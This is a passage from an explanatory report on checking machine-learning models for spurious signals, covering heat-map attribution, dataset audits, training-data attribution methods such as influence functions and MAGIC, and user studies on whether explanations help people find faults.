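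A concept test measures the effect of an idea that a person can name, such as "smiling", instead of single pixels. In the best-known one, TCAV, the developer collects pictures with and without the concept, finds the direction in the network's internal numbers that separates the two sets, and measures how the output changes with a small step in that direction. The developer has to think of the concept first and needs access to the network's internals. *Hide and Seek* (Tokas, Nair and colleagues, 2026) compared TCAV with a more direct measure, the change in output after the concept was hidden in the picture. Across three networks, the rank correlation between the two was only 0.19 to 0.32 for faces and 0.03 to 0.12 for everyday scenes. The paper promotes a rival method that also hides concepts, so the comparison favours that method. Still, a TCAV score seems to be a poor guide to how the output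 would change if a concept were removed.

### A photographer's watermark and hospital markers

The classic success of feature attribution involves a horse classifier. Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues (2019), in *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn*, used LRP to compare a neural network with an older type of image classifier, both trained on a standard collection of 9,963 photographs. Both did well on the collection's test pictures. The network's heat maps were brightest on the horse and rider, but in some pictures the older model's were brightest in the lower left corner, on a photographer's watermark that appeared in about a fifth of the horse pictures.

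The researchers then cut the watermark out of horse pictures, which greatly weakened the older model's predictions but barely affected the network's. When they pasted a watermark onto a picture of a Ferrari, the older model's answer changed from car to horse.

Checking thousands of heat maps by eye is slow, so Lapuschkin and colleagues also wrote a program that groups similar ones. It sorted the horse pictures into four groups: horses with riders, watermarks in upright pictures, watermarks in wide pictures, and hurdles and other riding scenery. It also revealed that the neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the plain borders that software had added to make the pictures square, a fault that manual inspection had missed.

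Hospital markers are a more dangerous case. Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018), in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American hospital systems. Of the X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, 34.2% were labelled as pneumonia, compared with only 1.2% of those from the National Institutes of Health (NIH). Ranking these patients by hospital alone gives an AUC of 0.861. A network trained on X-rays from both hospitals had an AUC of 0.931 on new X-rays from the two combined, but only 0.805 within Mount Sinai, 0.733 within the NIH and 0.815 in Indiana, the third system.

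A second network, trained to identify the hospital, was correct for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH X-rays. Its heat maps highlighted the metal tokens that technicians place in the corner of the picture. Cropping out the tokens would not have removed the signal, because in a sample of NIH X-rays, an average of 36 of the 49 regions in each picture were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty.

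These heat maps show how a network can recognise a hospital, but not whether the pneumonia model used that information. Zech and colleagues tested this by varying each hospital's pneumonia rate in the training data. When the rate was 5% at both, the model's AUC was 0.739 on new X-rays from those hospitals and 0.732 on X-rays from Indiana. When it was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on new X-rays from those hospitals but fell to 0.641 in Indiana. Indiana had only 39 pneumonia cases, so its figures are imprecise, but the drop is still clear.

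### The watermark retest

A heat map that is bright at a watermark seems to show that the model learned to use the watermark. Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026), in *Feature salience*, tested that assumption on 9,600 photographs, half of cats and half of dogs. They trained three kinds of network, which differed only in where the researchers had added a translucent watermark to the training pictures:

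- "tied" networks, with the watermark on 80% of dogs and 20% of cats
- "balanced" networks, with the watermark on half of each
- "clean" networks, with no watermarks

They measured performance by AUROC, another name for the AUC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Network | Test pictures with tied watermarks | Test pictures with balanced watermarks | Test pictures without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
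| Tied | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| Clean | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

The tied networks had learned to use the watermark, since their score fell from 0.92 to 0.79 when it no longer indicated the animal. The balanced networks did equally well on all three sets. If heat maps reflected what a network had learned, the watermark should have been much brighter for the tied networks than for the others.

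Clark and colleagues tried five methods, including integrated gradients, GradientSHAP and LRP with the settings from the horse study. All five highlighted the watermark in all three kinds of network, giving that area about twice the average importance. The area's scores were highest for the clean networks, which were trained on pictures without watermarks. When the same test pictures had no watermark, the area got about average importance. Depending on the method, the presence of a watermark in the test picture explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the area's scores, while whether the network was tied or balanced explained only 2% or 3%.

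The likely reason is that the watermark stands out. A simple edge-detection filter, which uses no information from any network, produced similar maps. The researchers then reversed the colour coding, so that dark pixels had high values and bright ones low values. The networks classified the animals about as well as before, but GradientSHAP and one version of LRP rated the watermark's area as less important when the watermark was present than when it was absent. Multiplying gradients by pixel values could cause this, because a pixel with a value near zero gets a score near zero however much the network depends on it.

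Some highlighting may also be harmless, because a balanced network may need to detect the watermark to recognize the animal underneath it.

The retest doesn't overturn the finding about horses, because Lapuschkin and colleagues confirmed it by cutting and pasting parts of the pictures. Their heat maps also differed between two models given the same pictures, so the maps did not depend on the pictures alone. But the two models were of very different types, and the heat maps would have been weak evidence without the cut-and-paste test.

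Clark and colleagues tested only one type of network, with the methods' default settings. They also ignored each score's sign (positive or negative), which shows whether the watermark pushed the answer towards "dog" or "cat". Signed scores might distinguish the networks better. Even so, a bright watermark on a heat map is not enough to conclude that a model relies on it.

A heat map can also miss a signal that a model relies on. In an experiment in *Training Feature Attribution for Vision Models* (2025), a network learned to recognise sheep by an artificial patch on the training pictures, so it often mistook sheep without the patch for cows. A heat map of such a mistake can't highlight the patch, because the patch isn't in the picture. A later section covers whether people who read heat maps find the fault, including the example of a classifier that told wolves from huskies by the snow.

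### Changing the signal and watching the output

The most direct check is to remove the suspected signal from some cases, add it to others and see whether the output changes. Almost any edit can change a model's output, so the developer also needs a control.

DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, used feature attributions to find misleading signals in models that detected COVID-19 from chest X-rays. Following earlier studies, they combined COVID-19 X-rays from publications and websites with X-rays of other patients from the NIH, so any difference between the sources predicted the label. Heat maps were often bright at the markers that show the left or right side of the body, so they swapped these markers between X-rays with and without COVID-19. As a control, they swapped random patches of the same size. Swapping the markers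 changed the predictions significantly more than swapping the random patches.

The models lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from other hospitals. DeGrave and colleagues warn that the remaining half may not all come from signs of disease. Networks can recognise a patient's sex from an X-ray, for example. If more men than women have COVID-19 at both the original hospitals and the others, a model that relies on sex will still do fairly well on the new X-rays. Testing a model at another hospital can therefore miss a misleading signal that both places share.

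The same check works for text. *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings* (2024) examined a model that sorted notes on chest X-rays into "finding" and "no finding". The researchers added the phrase "chest examination" to every note, which should not change any answer. The model then identified 2.1% more of the "no finding" notes and 2.2% fewer of the "finding" notes. These average changes are small, but the model also assigned "no finding" to a sentence that explicitly reported disease.

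Tokas and colleagues propose a method that automates the removal for pictures. It searches a collection for pictures that show a concept, hides the relevant area and records how the output changes. In tests of captioning models, ties and toasters led to more captions about men, and cakes and hair dryers to more captions about women.

### Training a comparison model

A developer can also train a second model on data in which the signal is absent or unrelated to the label, then test both models on cases where the signal no longer matches the label. In the cat and dog experiment, the networks trained on data that tied the signal to the label scored 0.79 on such cases, while those trained on balanced data scored 0.89. The gap shows that the first group relied on the signal, a reliance that the heat maps failed to isolate.

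If no such data exist, the developer can train a model on the suspected signal alone. In *All I Hear is Noise?*, Jouaiti and Ma (2026) did this with recordings of seven people with dysarthria, a disorder that affects control of the speech muscles, and eight people without it. With one set of audio features, a classifier trained only on the silent parts had an F1 score of 0.90, compared with 0.82 for one trained on the full recordings. The silent parts contain no speech, so the classifier must have used something else, such as background noise.

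Shapley values suggested that loudness was the cause, which was plausible because loudness depends partly on the microphone's position. When Jouaiti and Ma evened out the loudness, the highest Shapley values moved to other features, but the classifier trained on silence still scored 0.92. A developer who relied on the Shapley values might have stopped after correcting the loudness and left the fault in the data. The exact scores are not reliable with only 15 speakers, but classifiers trained on silence also did about as well as those trained on full recordings in several of the other collections Jouaiti and Ma tested.

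### Testing the dataset directly

Developers can look for possible spurious signals before training the main model. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (Drenkow, Pavlak et al., 2025) describes G-AUDIT, a method that scores each recorded property of the data, such as the patient's age or the year the image was taken, on utility and detectability. Utility measures how strongly the property is associated with the label, and detectability measures how well a model can infer the property from the input. A property is most likely to mislead a model when both scores are high.

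The researchers applied G-AUDIT to a collection of 25,331 skin pictures, labelled as malignant or benign.

| Property | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the picture | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Original picture height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Patient's age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Place on the body | 0.012 | 0.169 |
| Patient's sex | 0.003 | 0.168 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

The year and the picture's height have no medical meaning, but they can indicate which clinic or camera the picture came from. A model could infer the original height even after the researchers had resized every picture to the same dimensions. They estimate that a model relying on such a signal could lose about 0.2 of its AUC in the worst case. In intensive-care records, many of the properties that were easiest to detect were missing values, such as an unrecorded temperature.

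G-AUDIT can only test properties that someone recorded, and it finds ways a model could go wrong without showing that any model does. A developer also has to judge which associations are legitimate. Skin cancer, for instance, does become more common with age. Skin colour has a utility of 0.000, so it hardly predicts the label in this collection, but a model trained on the collection could still work less well on dark skin if there are too few pictures of it.

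### Comparing heat maps across a whole dataset

*Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space* (Achara, Triantafillou and colleagues, 2025) presents OSCAR, a method that compares different models' heat maps for thousands of pictures. In one test, the audited model had to recognise blond hair, but almost all the blond people in its training data were women and almost everyone else was a man. The researchers also trained a reference model for hair colour on more balanced data, and another model to predict sex.

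The method divides each heat map into squares and ranks the squares by importance. For each model, it then takes each square's median rank across all the test pictures. It uses the reference model's ranks to predict those of the audited model and the sex model, and keeps the differences between predicted and actual ranks. Suppose the jaw's predicted rank is tenth for both models, but its actual rank is third. If many squares differed in this way, the two sets of differences would be highly correlated, which would suggest that the audited model uses signs of sex to predict hair colour.

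For one type of network, the correlation was 0.96 or 0.97, depending on how the researchers divided the pictures. As they added more blond men and non-blond women to the training data, the correlation fell below zero. In chest X-rays labelled for fluid around the lungs, it fell from about 0.9 towards zero.

A common alternative is to test whether a simple classifier can predict a person's sex from the network's internal numbers. In the hair-colour test, the classifier did almost equally well whether the network's training data were skewed (an AUC of 0.98) or balanced (0.97). A network can therefore contain information about sex without relying on it for the task.

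OSCAR should avoid part of the problem that Clark and colleagues found. All three models receive the same pictures, so areas that are bright on the attribution maps only because they stand out should be bright for all three models and largely cancel out. But nobody has yet tested this with the watermark pictures. The method also needs roughly aligned pictures, a record of the protected attribute and enough data to train a fairly balanced reference model.

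An average over a dataset can hide a signal that appears in only some pictures. A follow-up by Achara, Manickam and colleagues (2026), *Discovery and Spatial Characterisation of Multiple Shortcut Groups*, makes the comparison for each picture and then groups pictures with similar patterns. Error rates differed between the groups, so a developer can start with the groups that have the highest rates.

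### Attributions on newer data

There is little evidence on whether attributions remain reliable as data age. *On the Impact of Temporal Concept Drift on Model Explanations* (Zhao, Chrysostomou and colleagues, 2022) tested eight attribution methods on BERT, an early language model, trained on six sets of dated texts, including news, fact-checks and product reviews. The study applied the methods to texts from the training period and from two later periods. One test removed the words with the highest attribution scores. If the scores are right, this should change the prediction more than removing random words.

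In three of the six sets, the model became less accurate on later texts, but the quality of the attributions fell for some methods and rose for others. The most reliable method combined gradients with attention weights, which control how much each word affects the others in a language model. On restaurant and business reviews, it did more than twice as well as random scores in every period. A method that worked on the original test data may not work on this year's data, so developers have to repeat the removal test on recent cases.

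New content in the inputs may also mislead a developer. In the watermark experiment, the attributions for the clean networks gave the most importance to a watermark that was absent from their training data. If a hospital buys a scanner that prints a new logo on every X-ray, the logo may be the brightest part of the heat map even though the model never learned to link it to disease. Covering the logo and comparing the predictions would show whether it affects them.

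## Tracing a result back to training examples

A feature attribution may show that a lending model relied on an applicant's age, but it doesn't identify which past borrowers' records led the model to do so. Training data attribution estimates how much each training example contributed to a given output. The standard measure is how much the output would change if a developer removed the example and retrained the model.

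Suppose a simple model estimates an applicant's risk as the default rate among ten similar past borrowers. The records list four of them as defaulting, so the estimate is 40%. One of the four actually repaid, but a clerk entered the wrong label. Without that record, the estimate would be 3 in 9, or 33%, so including it added about 7 percentage points. Correcting the label instead would give 3 in 10, or 30%.

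Removing any of the three correct default records would also lower the estimate by 7 points. Attribution therefore narrows the search from ten records to four, but someone has to check the files to find the wrong one.

### Why developers don't retrain for every example

Measuring every example's contribution this way would take a million training runs for a model with a million training examples. Finding the most influential group of a given size is harder still, and Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026) note in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* that it is generally intractable. A set of only 1,000 examples contains about 2.6 × 10²³ possible groups of 10.

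Chance also complicates the comparison. Training usually starts from random parameters and takes the examples in random order, so two models trained on identical data will differ slightly. After a single retraining, developers can't tell how much of the change came from removing the example and how much came from chance.

### Influence functions

An influence function estimates the effect of removing an example without retraining. For one of n examples, the estimate is

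change in output ≈ (1/n) × g_output · H⁻¹ · g_example

The last term, g_example, is the gradient of the loss on that example, which gives the direction and strength of its pull on the model's parameters. This gradient is close to zero if the model already fits the example almost perfectly. H, the Hessian, describes how sharply the average loss curves around the trained parameters. Multiplying by its inverse converts the gradient into a change in the parameters, which is larger in directions where the loss is nearly flat. g_output is the rate at which the output changes as the parameters change, and 1/n is the example's weight in the average loss.

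The default-rate model has one parameter, p = 0.4, which is also its output, so g_output is 1. With the squared loss (p − y)², a default (y = 1) has a gradient of 2 × (0.4 − 1) = −1.2, and H is 2. The formula gives

(1/10) × 1 × (1/2) × (−1.2) = −0.06

or a fall of 6 points, when the true fall is 6.7. The error arises because the formula measures the effect of a tiny change in the example's weight and extends it in a straight line to complete removal.

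To estimate the effect of removing a group of examples, developers usually add up the individual estimates, which can make the error much larger. Adding the estimates for all four defaults predicts that the default rate would fall by 24 points, but removing them all would cut it from 40% to zero.

Adding two near-duplicates to the training data has about the same effect as adding one, but summing their individual influence scores counts both. In *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026) correct for this by adding a term for each pair of examples that is positive when both push the model in similar directions. Across six combinations of dataset and model, their estimates matched retraining results substantially better than the simple sum did.

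Neural networks violate some of the formula's assumptions. Their parameters are rarely at an exact minimum of the loss, and the Hessian often has no stable inverse (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026, *Understanding AI from the Inside*). The Hessian is also enormous, with 10¹⁸ entries for a model with a billion parameters. Researchers stabilise the inverse by adding a small constant to the curvature in every direction, and they reduce the Hessian's size with approximations such as K-FAC, which treats each layer separately. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, K-FAC stores 2 million numbers instead of a trillion.

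### TRAK, MAGIC and tests against real retraining

Another approach, called datamodels, is to train many models on random parts of the data and fit a regression that predicts a model's output based on which examples it was trained on. Each example's coefficient is its estimated contribution to the output. This takes a great many training runs, and TRAK is a substitute that needs far fewer. It treats the trained network as approximately linear, so that an example's gradient summarises its effect. It then uses random projections to compress each gradient into a much shorter list of numbers, while roughly preserving how similar any two gradients are. It computes the contributions from these lists and averages them over several trained models to reduce the effect of chance.

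MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) computes the influence function exactly by working backwards through every step of training. It holds the starting parameters and the order of the examples fixed, so its estimates apply to one particular model rather than to the average of many.

To test such estimates, researchers remove a random part of the training data, retrain the model and record its loss on a test case. They repeat this with different random parts, then compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. A score of 1 means the method ranked all the removals correctly, and 0 means it did no better than guessing.

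When Ilyas and Engstrom removed 1% of the data at a time, MAGIC scored 0.96 for an image classifier, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on sample instructions and answers, it scored 0.97, and the earlier methods did no better than guessing. MAGIC became less accurate as the share of data removed rose to 20%. The tests removed examples at random, whereas a developer looking for a fault removes the highest-ranked ones. Removing those can change the model more, so the developer should confirm the result by retraining without them.

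To explain each output, MAGIC needs three to five times as much computation as training the model. TRAK took at least 20 times as long as MAGIC to explain one output of the image classifier, but it needs little extra computation to explain more outputs. MAGIC therefore suits a developer with one important question. That question can be about a gap between groups, because MAGIC works for any single number that varies smoothly with the model's parameters, such as the difference between two groups' average scores.

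Few developers can check the estimates for a large model, because doing so takes hundreds of retraining runs. In *Traceprop*, Nautiyal (2026) recorded the necessary gradients while fine-tuning a billion-parameter model, which added only 2.6% to the training time, but could properly measure the quality of the estimates only on a small model.

Nautiyal also tested whether attribution could find mislabelled examples. It did no better than two simpler measures, the size of each example's gradient and the similarity of examples' representations inside the model. A developer who only wants a list of suspicious labels can start with those measures.

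### Ranking examples by their effect on a group gap

To look for the source of unfairness, a developer replaces the single output in these calculations with a gap between groups. But examples whose removal shrinks the gap are not necessarily harmful. Suppose a lender's model wrongly rejects 10% of creditworthy applicants in group A and 20% in group B, and the developer tries removing two different sets of records:

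| Records removed | Wrongly rejected, group A | Wrongly rejected, group B | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10% | 20% | 10 points |
| Set 1 | 10% | 14% | 4 points |
| Set 2 | 17% | 21% | 4 points |

Removing either set shrinks the gap by the same amount, but removing set 2 also makes the model worse for every group. The developer therefore needs to estimate the effect of each removal on each group as well as on the gap.

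An early system for this purpose, Gopher, describes the influential examples in readable terms instead of listing them one by one. Pradhan, Zhu and colleagues (2021), in *Interpretable Data-Based Explanations for Fairness Debugging*, designed it to search for subgroups such as "women aged 45 or over". It estimates each subgroup's responsibility for the gap as

(gap before removal − gap after removal) / gap before removal

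Gopher's search starts with broad subgroups of the training data and refines the influential ones. Retraining the model for every candidate would be too slow, taking more than a day for 10,000 candidates at ten seconds each, so Gopher uses influence functions to choose the subgroups. The researchers then retrained the model without each chosen subgroup to measure the real change.

On German credit records, a logistic regression model rated older people as safer borrowers. Women aged 45 or over made up 5% of the data, and removing their records cut the demographic parity gap between age groups by 55%. Most of the older people in the influential subgroups were labeled as good risks. Those labels may well be correct, so the result shows where the model's higher ratings for older people came from, but not that the records are wrong.

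Gopher did less well on income data with a neural network, for which its influence estimates were much too low. The top subgroup contained 8% of the data, and removing it cut the gap between men and women by only 12%. A known fault in these data is that they record household income for married people, most of whom are men. Removing everyone who was married, about 47% of the data, eliminated almost all of the gap. Gopher did not list this subgroup among its top three because its ranking favours small subgroups, so a developer reading only that list could have missed the labelling fault.

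Pradhan and colleagues also planted misleading examples in the training data. A standard program for detecting outliers found none of them because they resembled the genuine data. When the researchers instead divided the data into clusters and ranked the clusters by estimated influence, the top two contained almost 70% of the planted examples.

In *Data Debiasing with Datamodels (D3M)*, Jain, Hamidieh and colleagues (2024) used TRAK to find the training examples that most reduced accuracy for the worst-served groups. In one test, a model classified photographs of faces as young or old. The training data contained 40,000 pictures of young women and old men but only 10,000 of old women and young men, so the model could use sex as a clue to age. Its accuracy for the worst-served group was 56.7%.

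D3M scores each training picture by averaging its estimated effect on test pictures from each group, giving more weight to groups with higher losses. Removing the roughly 10,000 pictures with negative scores raised the worst group's accuracy to 75.6%. Removing 30,000 pictures at random to make the groups equal in size raised it to only 68.5%. Giving the smaller groups more weight in training worked as well as D3M, but it requires a record of every training picture's group, while D3M needs group records only for a smaller validation set.

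The flagged pictures also helped explain the failure. The worst-scoring subgroups included young people with grey hair and old people with bushy eyebrows, and many pictures in these subgroups were mislabelled. A developer who audited only group sizes would have collected more pictures of old women and young men and left those errors in place.

Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *IFFair*, compute each training example's influence on the disadvantaged group and on the other group separately. One version of the method flags examples whose removal should reduce the disadvantaged group's loss and increase the other group's. A second version flags every example whose removal should shift the difference between the groups in the disadvantaged group's favour. Both versions then give the flagged examples less weight in training, within a limit on the loss of overall performance. In tests using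 logistic regression, with four fairness measures on seven datasets, the first version at least halved the gap between the groups in 17 of the 28 cases, and the second did so in 19.

Attribution can also help examine one person's result. The method in *Analyzing Fairness of Neural Network Prediction via Counterfactual Dataset Generation* (2026) generates altered versions of the training data to show whether biased labels could have affected that person's prediction.

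### Finding a matching text and finding a cause

For language models, a simpler approach is to search the training text for phrases from the model's answer. OLMoTrace, which Barez and colleagues describe, does this across trillions of words and word fragments. In one answer about the singer Celine Dion, the matches included "performing at a young age and gained". Many biographies could contain that phrase, so a match is weak evidence that the model learned the answer from a particular page. Even when a page contains the false claim a model repeated, removing that page may not change the model's answer if a thousand others say the same.

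A training example can influence an output without sharing any wording with it. When a model was asked to translate into Chinese a story about playing frisbee with a dog, influence functions identified a passage about a singer's career in English and Chinese. The passage has nothing to do with dogs, but it could have helped the model learn to translate.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) retrained small language models on controlled parts of the data to test the training examples that influence functions select. They examined grammar and factual knowledge. On average, the selected examples were relevant to the output, but some did not contain the grammatical pattern or fact in question. A developer may therefore be unable to tell whether such an example is indirectly useful or was selected by mistake.

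With generated data, researchers can compare an example's provenance, the record of where it came from, with its effect on the model. In *From Behavior to Provenance*, Bouadi, Bouarour and colleagues (2026) used a program to create 5,000 artificial prediction tasks and record what it had built into each one, such as missing values or a spurious signal. They trained a small model on these tasks and tested it on 22 real datasets.

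Removing the 5% of tasks ranked highest by influence functions lowered the model's average AUC by 0.013, while removing random tasks lowered it by 0.002. Removing the lowest-ranked tasks raised it by 0.003. These effects are small, but their order matches the ranking. Choosing tasks by the similarity of their internal representations worked worse than choosing at random.

The researchers then tested the model on data that contained a spurious signal. TracIn, which compares the gradients of training and test examples at several points during training, was best at finding tasks with such a signal. These tasks were 1.81 times as common in its top 5% as in the whole collection, compared with 1.60 times for influence functions. But when the researchers considered only the tasks with the signal and removed the top-ranked ones, removing those chosen by influence functions lowered the AUC by 0.030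 more than random removal did, compared with 0.023 for TracIn's choices. This difference is small and comes from only a few retraining runs, but it is a reason for developers not to judge an attribution method by whether the examples it selects look right.

### When the training data are not available

Many developers build on another company's model and cannot see its training data. *Exploring Training Data Attribution under Limited Access Constraints* (2025) points out that an outsider's options depend largely on how much that company discloses. One option is to send the company the cases that went wrong and ask it to run the attribution, which it can do without releasing the data.

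An outsider can still measure unfairness by sending the model queries. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) describes a program trained on 1,155 models with known demographic parity gaps to estimate another model's gap from its answers. The estimate doesn't identify the training examples that caused the gap. To narrow down the cause, the outsider has to use tests that need only the model's outputs, such as paired applications, comparisons with a second measure of the outcome, and questions about facts that have changed.

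Developers who fine-tune a commercial model on their own examples can investigate those examples. The method in *Daunce* (2025) can work through a provider's fine-tuning interface, without access to the model's parameters. Its estimates agreed with real retraining almost as well as they did with full access. If the developer already suspects one batch of examples, it may be simpler to fine-tune the model again without that batch and compare the results. Neither approach can trace a fault to the provider's original training text, but if the fault is present before fine-tuning, the developer's examples did not introduce it.

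## Whether people find the faults when given explanations

Explanations are supposed to help people find faults. Researchers can test this by explaining a faulty model to people and checking whether they notice the fault. The results depend heavily on who takes part, how visible the fault is, whether participants are warned, and what the comparison group sees.

### Wolves, huskies and snow

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) describes the best-known test and introduces LIME, a feature attribution method that fits a simple model to a complex model's behaviour around one input. For the test, the researchers deliberately trained a bad classifier to tell wolves from huskies. In its 20 training photographs, every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so it learned to predict "wolf" whenever there was snow or a light background at the bottom of the picture.

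The participants were 27 graduate students who had taken at least one machine learning course. They first saw ten photographs with the classifier's answers. The classifier got eight right but misidentified a husky in snow and a wolf without snow. Without warning the students about the snow, the researchers asked whether they trusted the classifier and how they thought it told the animals apart. The students then saw the same photographs with LIME's explanations and answered again. The number who trusted the classifier fell from 10 to 3, and the number who mentioned snow or the background rose from 12 to 25.

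The study had no separate comparison group. Every student saw the explanations after a question that prompted them to look for a rule, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the pictures a second time.

*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) repeated the experiment with 242 crowd workers and proper comparison groups. Each participant saw only one type of display. In each of three rounds, participants studied five photographs with the network's answers, then predicted its answers for seven new photographs without any explanation. The network had misclassified half of the photographs, so someone who simply recognised the animals would have matched its answers only half the time. Nobody told the participants that the network relied on the background.

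One comparison group saw only the network's answers. Another also saw a dummy heat map, which highlighted whatever stood out in the picture and used no information from the network. The researchers repeated the experiment with two other tasks, with about 240 people for each. One task was to sort leaves from two plant families, and the other used red foxes and kit foxes, which a standard network often confuses. The table gives the share of the network's answers that participants predicted correctly, averaged over the three tests.

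| Display during practice | Wolves and huskies | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 62% | 75% | 60% |
| Dummy heat map | 59% | 77% | 56% |
| Grad-CAM | 82% | 83% | 54% |
| Occlusion | 75% | 83% | 55% |
| SmoothGrad | 74% | 85% | 56% |
| Integrated gradients | 71% | 83% | 59% |
| Gradient times input | 66% | 80% | 57% |
| Plain gradient | 66% | 85% | 60% |

For wolves and huskies, Grad-CAM, occlusion and SmoothGrad did significantly better than showing the answers alone. This supports the original finding with a much better design. For the foxes, no method helped. Colin and colleagues suggest that a heat map shows which part of an image a network uses, but not which feature of that part. Snow and grass look different, so the location is enough. But if the map highlights the ears of both foxes, a person still doesn't know which feature of the ears matters. Fel (2024), in *Sparks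 of Explainability*, similarly concludes that heat maps can reveal simple biases but fail in complex cases.

Researchers often use the removal test on heat maps, deleting pixels instead of words. The methods that did best on this test were not the most useful to people, so a developer can't use the test to choose the heat map that colleagues will understand best.

### Data scientists and a filled-in value

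The researchers who found the filled-in lung measurements in the intensive-care data were experts in additive models. Kaur and colleagues (2020) tested whether other data scientists would find a similar fault. *Use-Case-Grounded Simulations for Explanation Evaluation* (Chen, Johnson and colleagues, 2022) describes that study and a follow-up.

To simulate missing values, Kaur and colleagues replaced the ages of 10% of the high earners in a set of income data with the average, 38. They also added a feature that repeated information already in the data. Eleven data scientists explored the data with an additive model and with SHAP, a tool that computes Shapley values. The researchers asked them to suggest possible faults but didn't name any. Four mentioned the missing values, and three mentioned the redundant feature.

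With so few people, the true success rate for the missing values could be anywhere from about 15% to 65%. Nobody did the same task without explanations, so the study can't show whether the tools helped.

In the follow-up, Chen and colleagues tested whether the explanations contained the information needed to detect the missing-value fault. They trained a program to judge from the explanations whether a model's training data had this fault. They then gave the same task to 80 crowd workers, 20 for each type of display. Each worker practised on 15 models, with feedback, and then judged another 15.

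| Display | Program's accuracy | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 100% | 67% |
| Additive model | 100% | 64% |
| LIME | 76% | 48% |
| Model's predictions only | 67% | 41% |

SHAP and the additive model helped people significantly more than LIME or the predictions alone. But people using these two displays were still wrong about a third of the time, while the program made no mistakes given the same displays, so people missed much of the information they contained.

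The number of records explained also mattered. These results came from explanations of 1,000 records at a time, which the crowd workers saw as scatter plots. The program's accuracy fell to 84% with SHAP values for only ten records, and to 63% with one. A developer who examines explanations one case at a time may therefore be unable to find this kind of fault.

The crowd workers knew which fault to look for and had practised finding it, so their task was easier than the data scientists' and the two success rates are not comparable.

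### Planted tags, stripes and blur

A developer who receives a finished model usually doesn't know what its fault is. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues studied that situation in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (2022). They trained networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and identify dog breeds. They planted a hospital tag, vertical stripes or a blurred background in the training pictures of one class, such as children before puberty.

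To confirm that a network had learned the signal, the researchers added it to pictures that the network had put in classes other than the one tied to the signal. They counted the network as faulty if its answer then switched to the tied class more than 85% of the time. To count as sound, a network had to switch less than 10% of the time for every signal.

They then computed three measures of how reliable the explanations were. For heat maps, each measure is the visual similarity of two maps, where 1 means they are identical. The researchers treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity, 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate and above 0.75 as high. The table gives the range across four attribution methods for the hand X-rays.

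| Measure | Maps compared | Desired score | Tag | Blur |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known signal detection | Faulty network's map of a picture with the signal, and an ideal map of the signal alone | High | 0.65–0.81 | 0.13–0.21 |
| Cause for concern | Faulty and sound networks' maps of a picture without the signal | Low | 0.35–0.75 | 0.24–0.64 |
| False alarm | Faulty and sound networks' maps of a picture with the signal | Low | 0.51–0.68 | 0.47–0.51 |

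The heat maps located the tag fairly well in pictures that contained it, but hardly located the blur. The false alarm scores were moderate because the maps also tended to highlight the tag for networks without the fault. The later watermark experiment with cats and dogs found the same problem.

The cause-for-concern scores are harder to interpret. They represent the situation of a developer who has only pictures without the signal. If the faulty network's maps look like the sound network's, the developer will see no sign of the fault. For the tag, three of the four methods scored below 0.4, so the maps did differ. But two sound networks may also produce different maps, and a difference is useful only if a person can recognise it as a sign of a fault. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that the maps would not reveal an unknown signal.

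The researchers applied the same three comparisons to concept tests and to rankings of influential training examples. Concept tests detected the tag and the stripes when they tested for them by name, but not the blur. Tests of other concepts, such as the wrist, gave no sign that the network was faulty. Rankings of training examples could reveal a signal only if the developer started from a picture that contained it.

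### Two hundred people judge faulty models

Adebayo and colleagues also recruited 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model. The participants rated dog-breed classifiers, some sound and some faulty, by how likely they were to recommend each one for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned only a randomly chosen group about possible spurious signals. Participants saw SmoothGrad heat maps, concept tests, influential training examples or, for comparison, only the model's predictions. The table gives the median ratings.

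| Display | Sound model, no warning | Faulty model, no warning | Sound model, warning | Faulty model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat maps | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Concept tests | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training examples | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Predictions only | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |

Without a warning, participants did not reliably reject the faulty models with any method. All three types of explanation lowered their median rating from 4 to 3, a statistically significant change, but 3 is only the middle of the scale. Training examples lowered the rating of sound models just as much, so they seem to have made people more doubtful without helping them tell faulty models from sound ones. With a warning, only participants who saw concept tests rejected the faulty models.

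Heat maps may have helped a little, since people who saw them gave sound models a median rating one point higher than faulty ones, whether or not they had been warned. But these medians are rough. Warned participants who saw only predictions rated the faulty models higher than the sound ones, probably by chance.

Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022), in *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, replied that explanations contain more information about unknown signals than these results suggest. For each planted signal, they trained 100 faulty and 100 sound networks on pictures of simple shapes. They then trained a program to tell faulty networks from sound ones using the explanations of 70 networks of each kind, and tested it on the rest, where guessing would be right 50% of the time.

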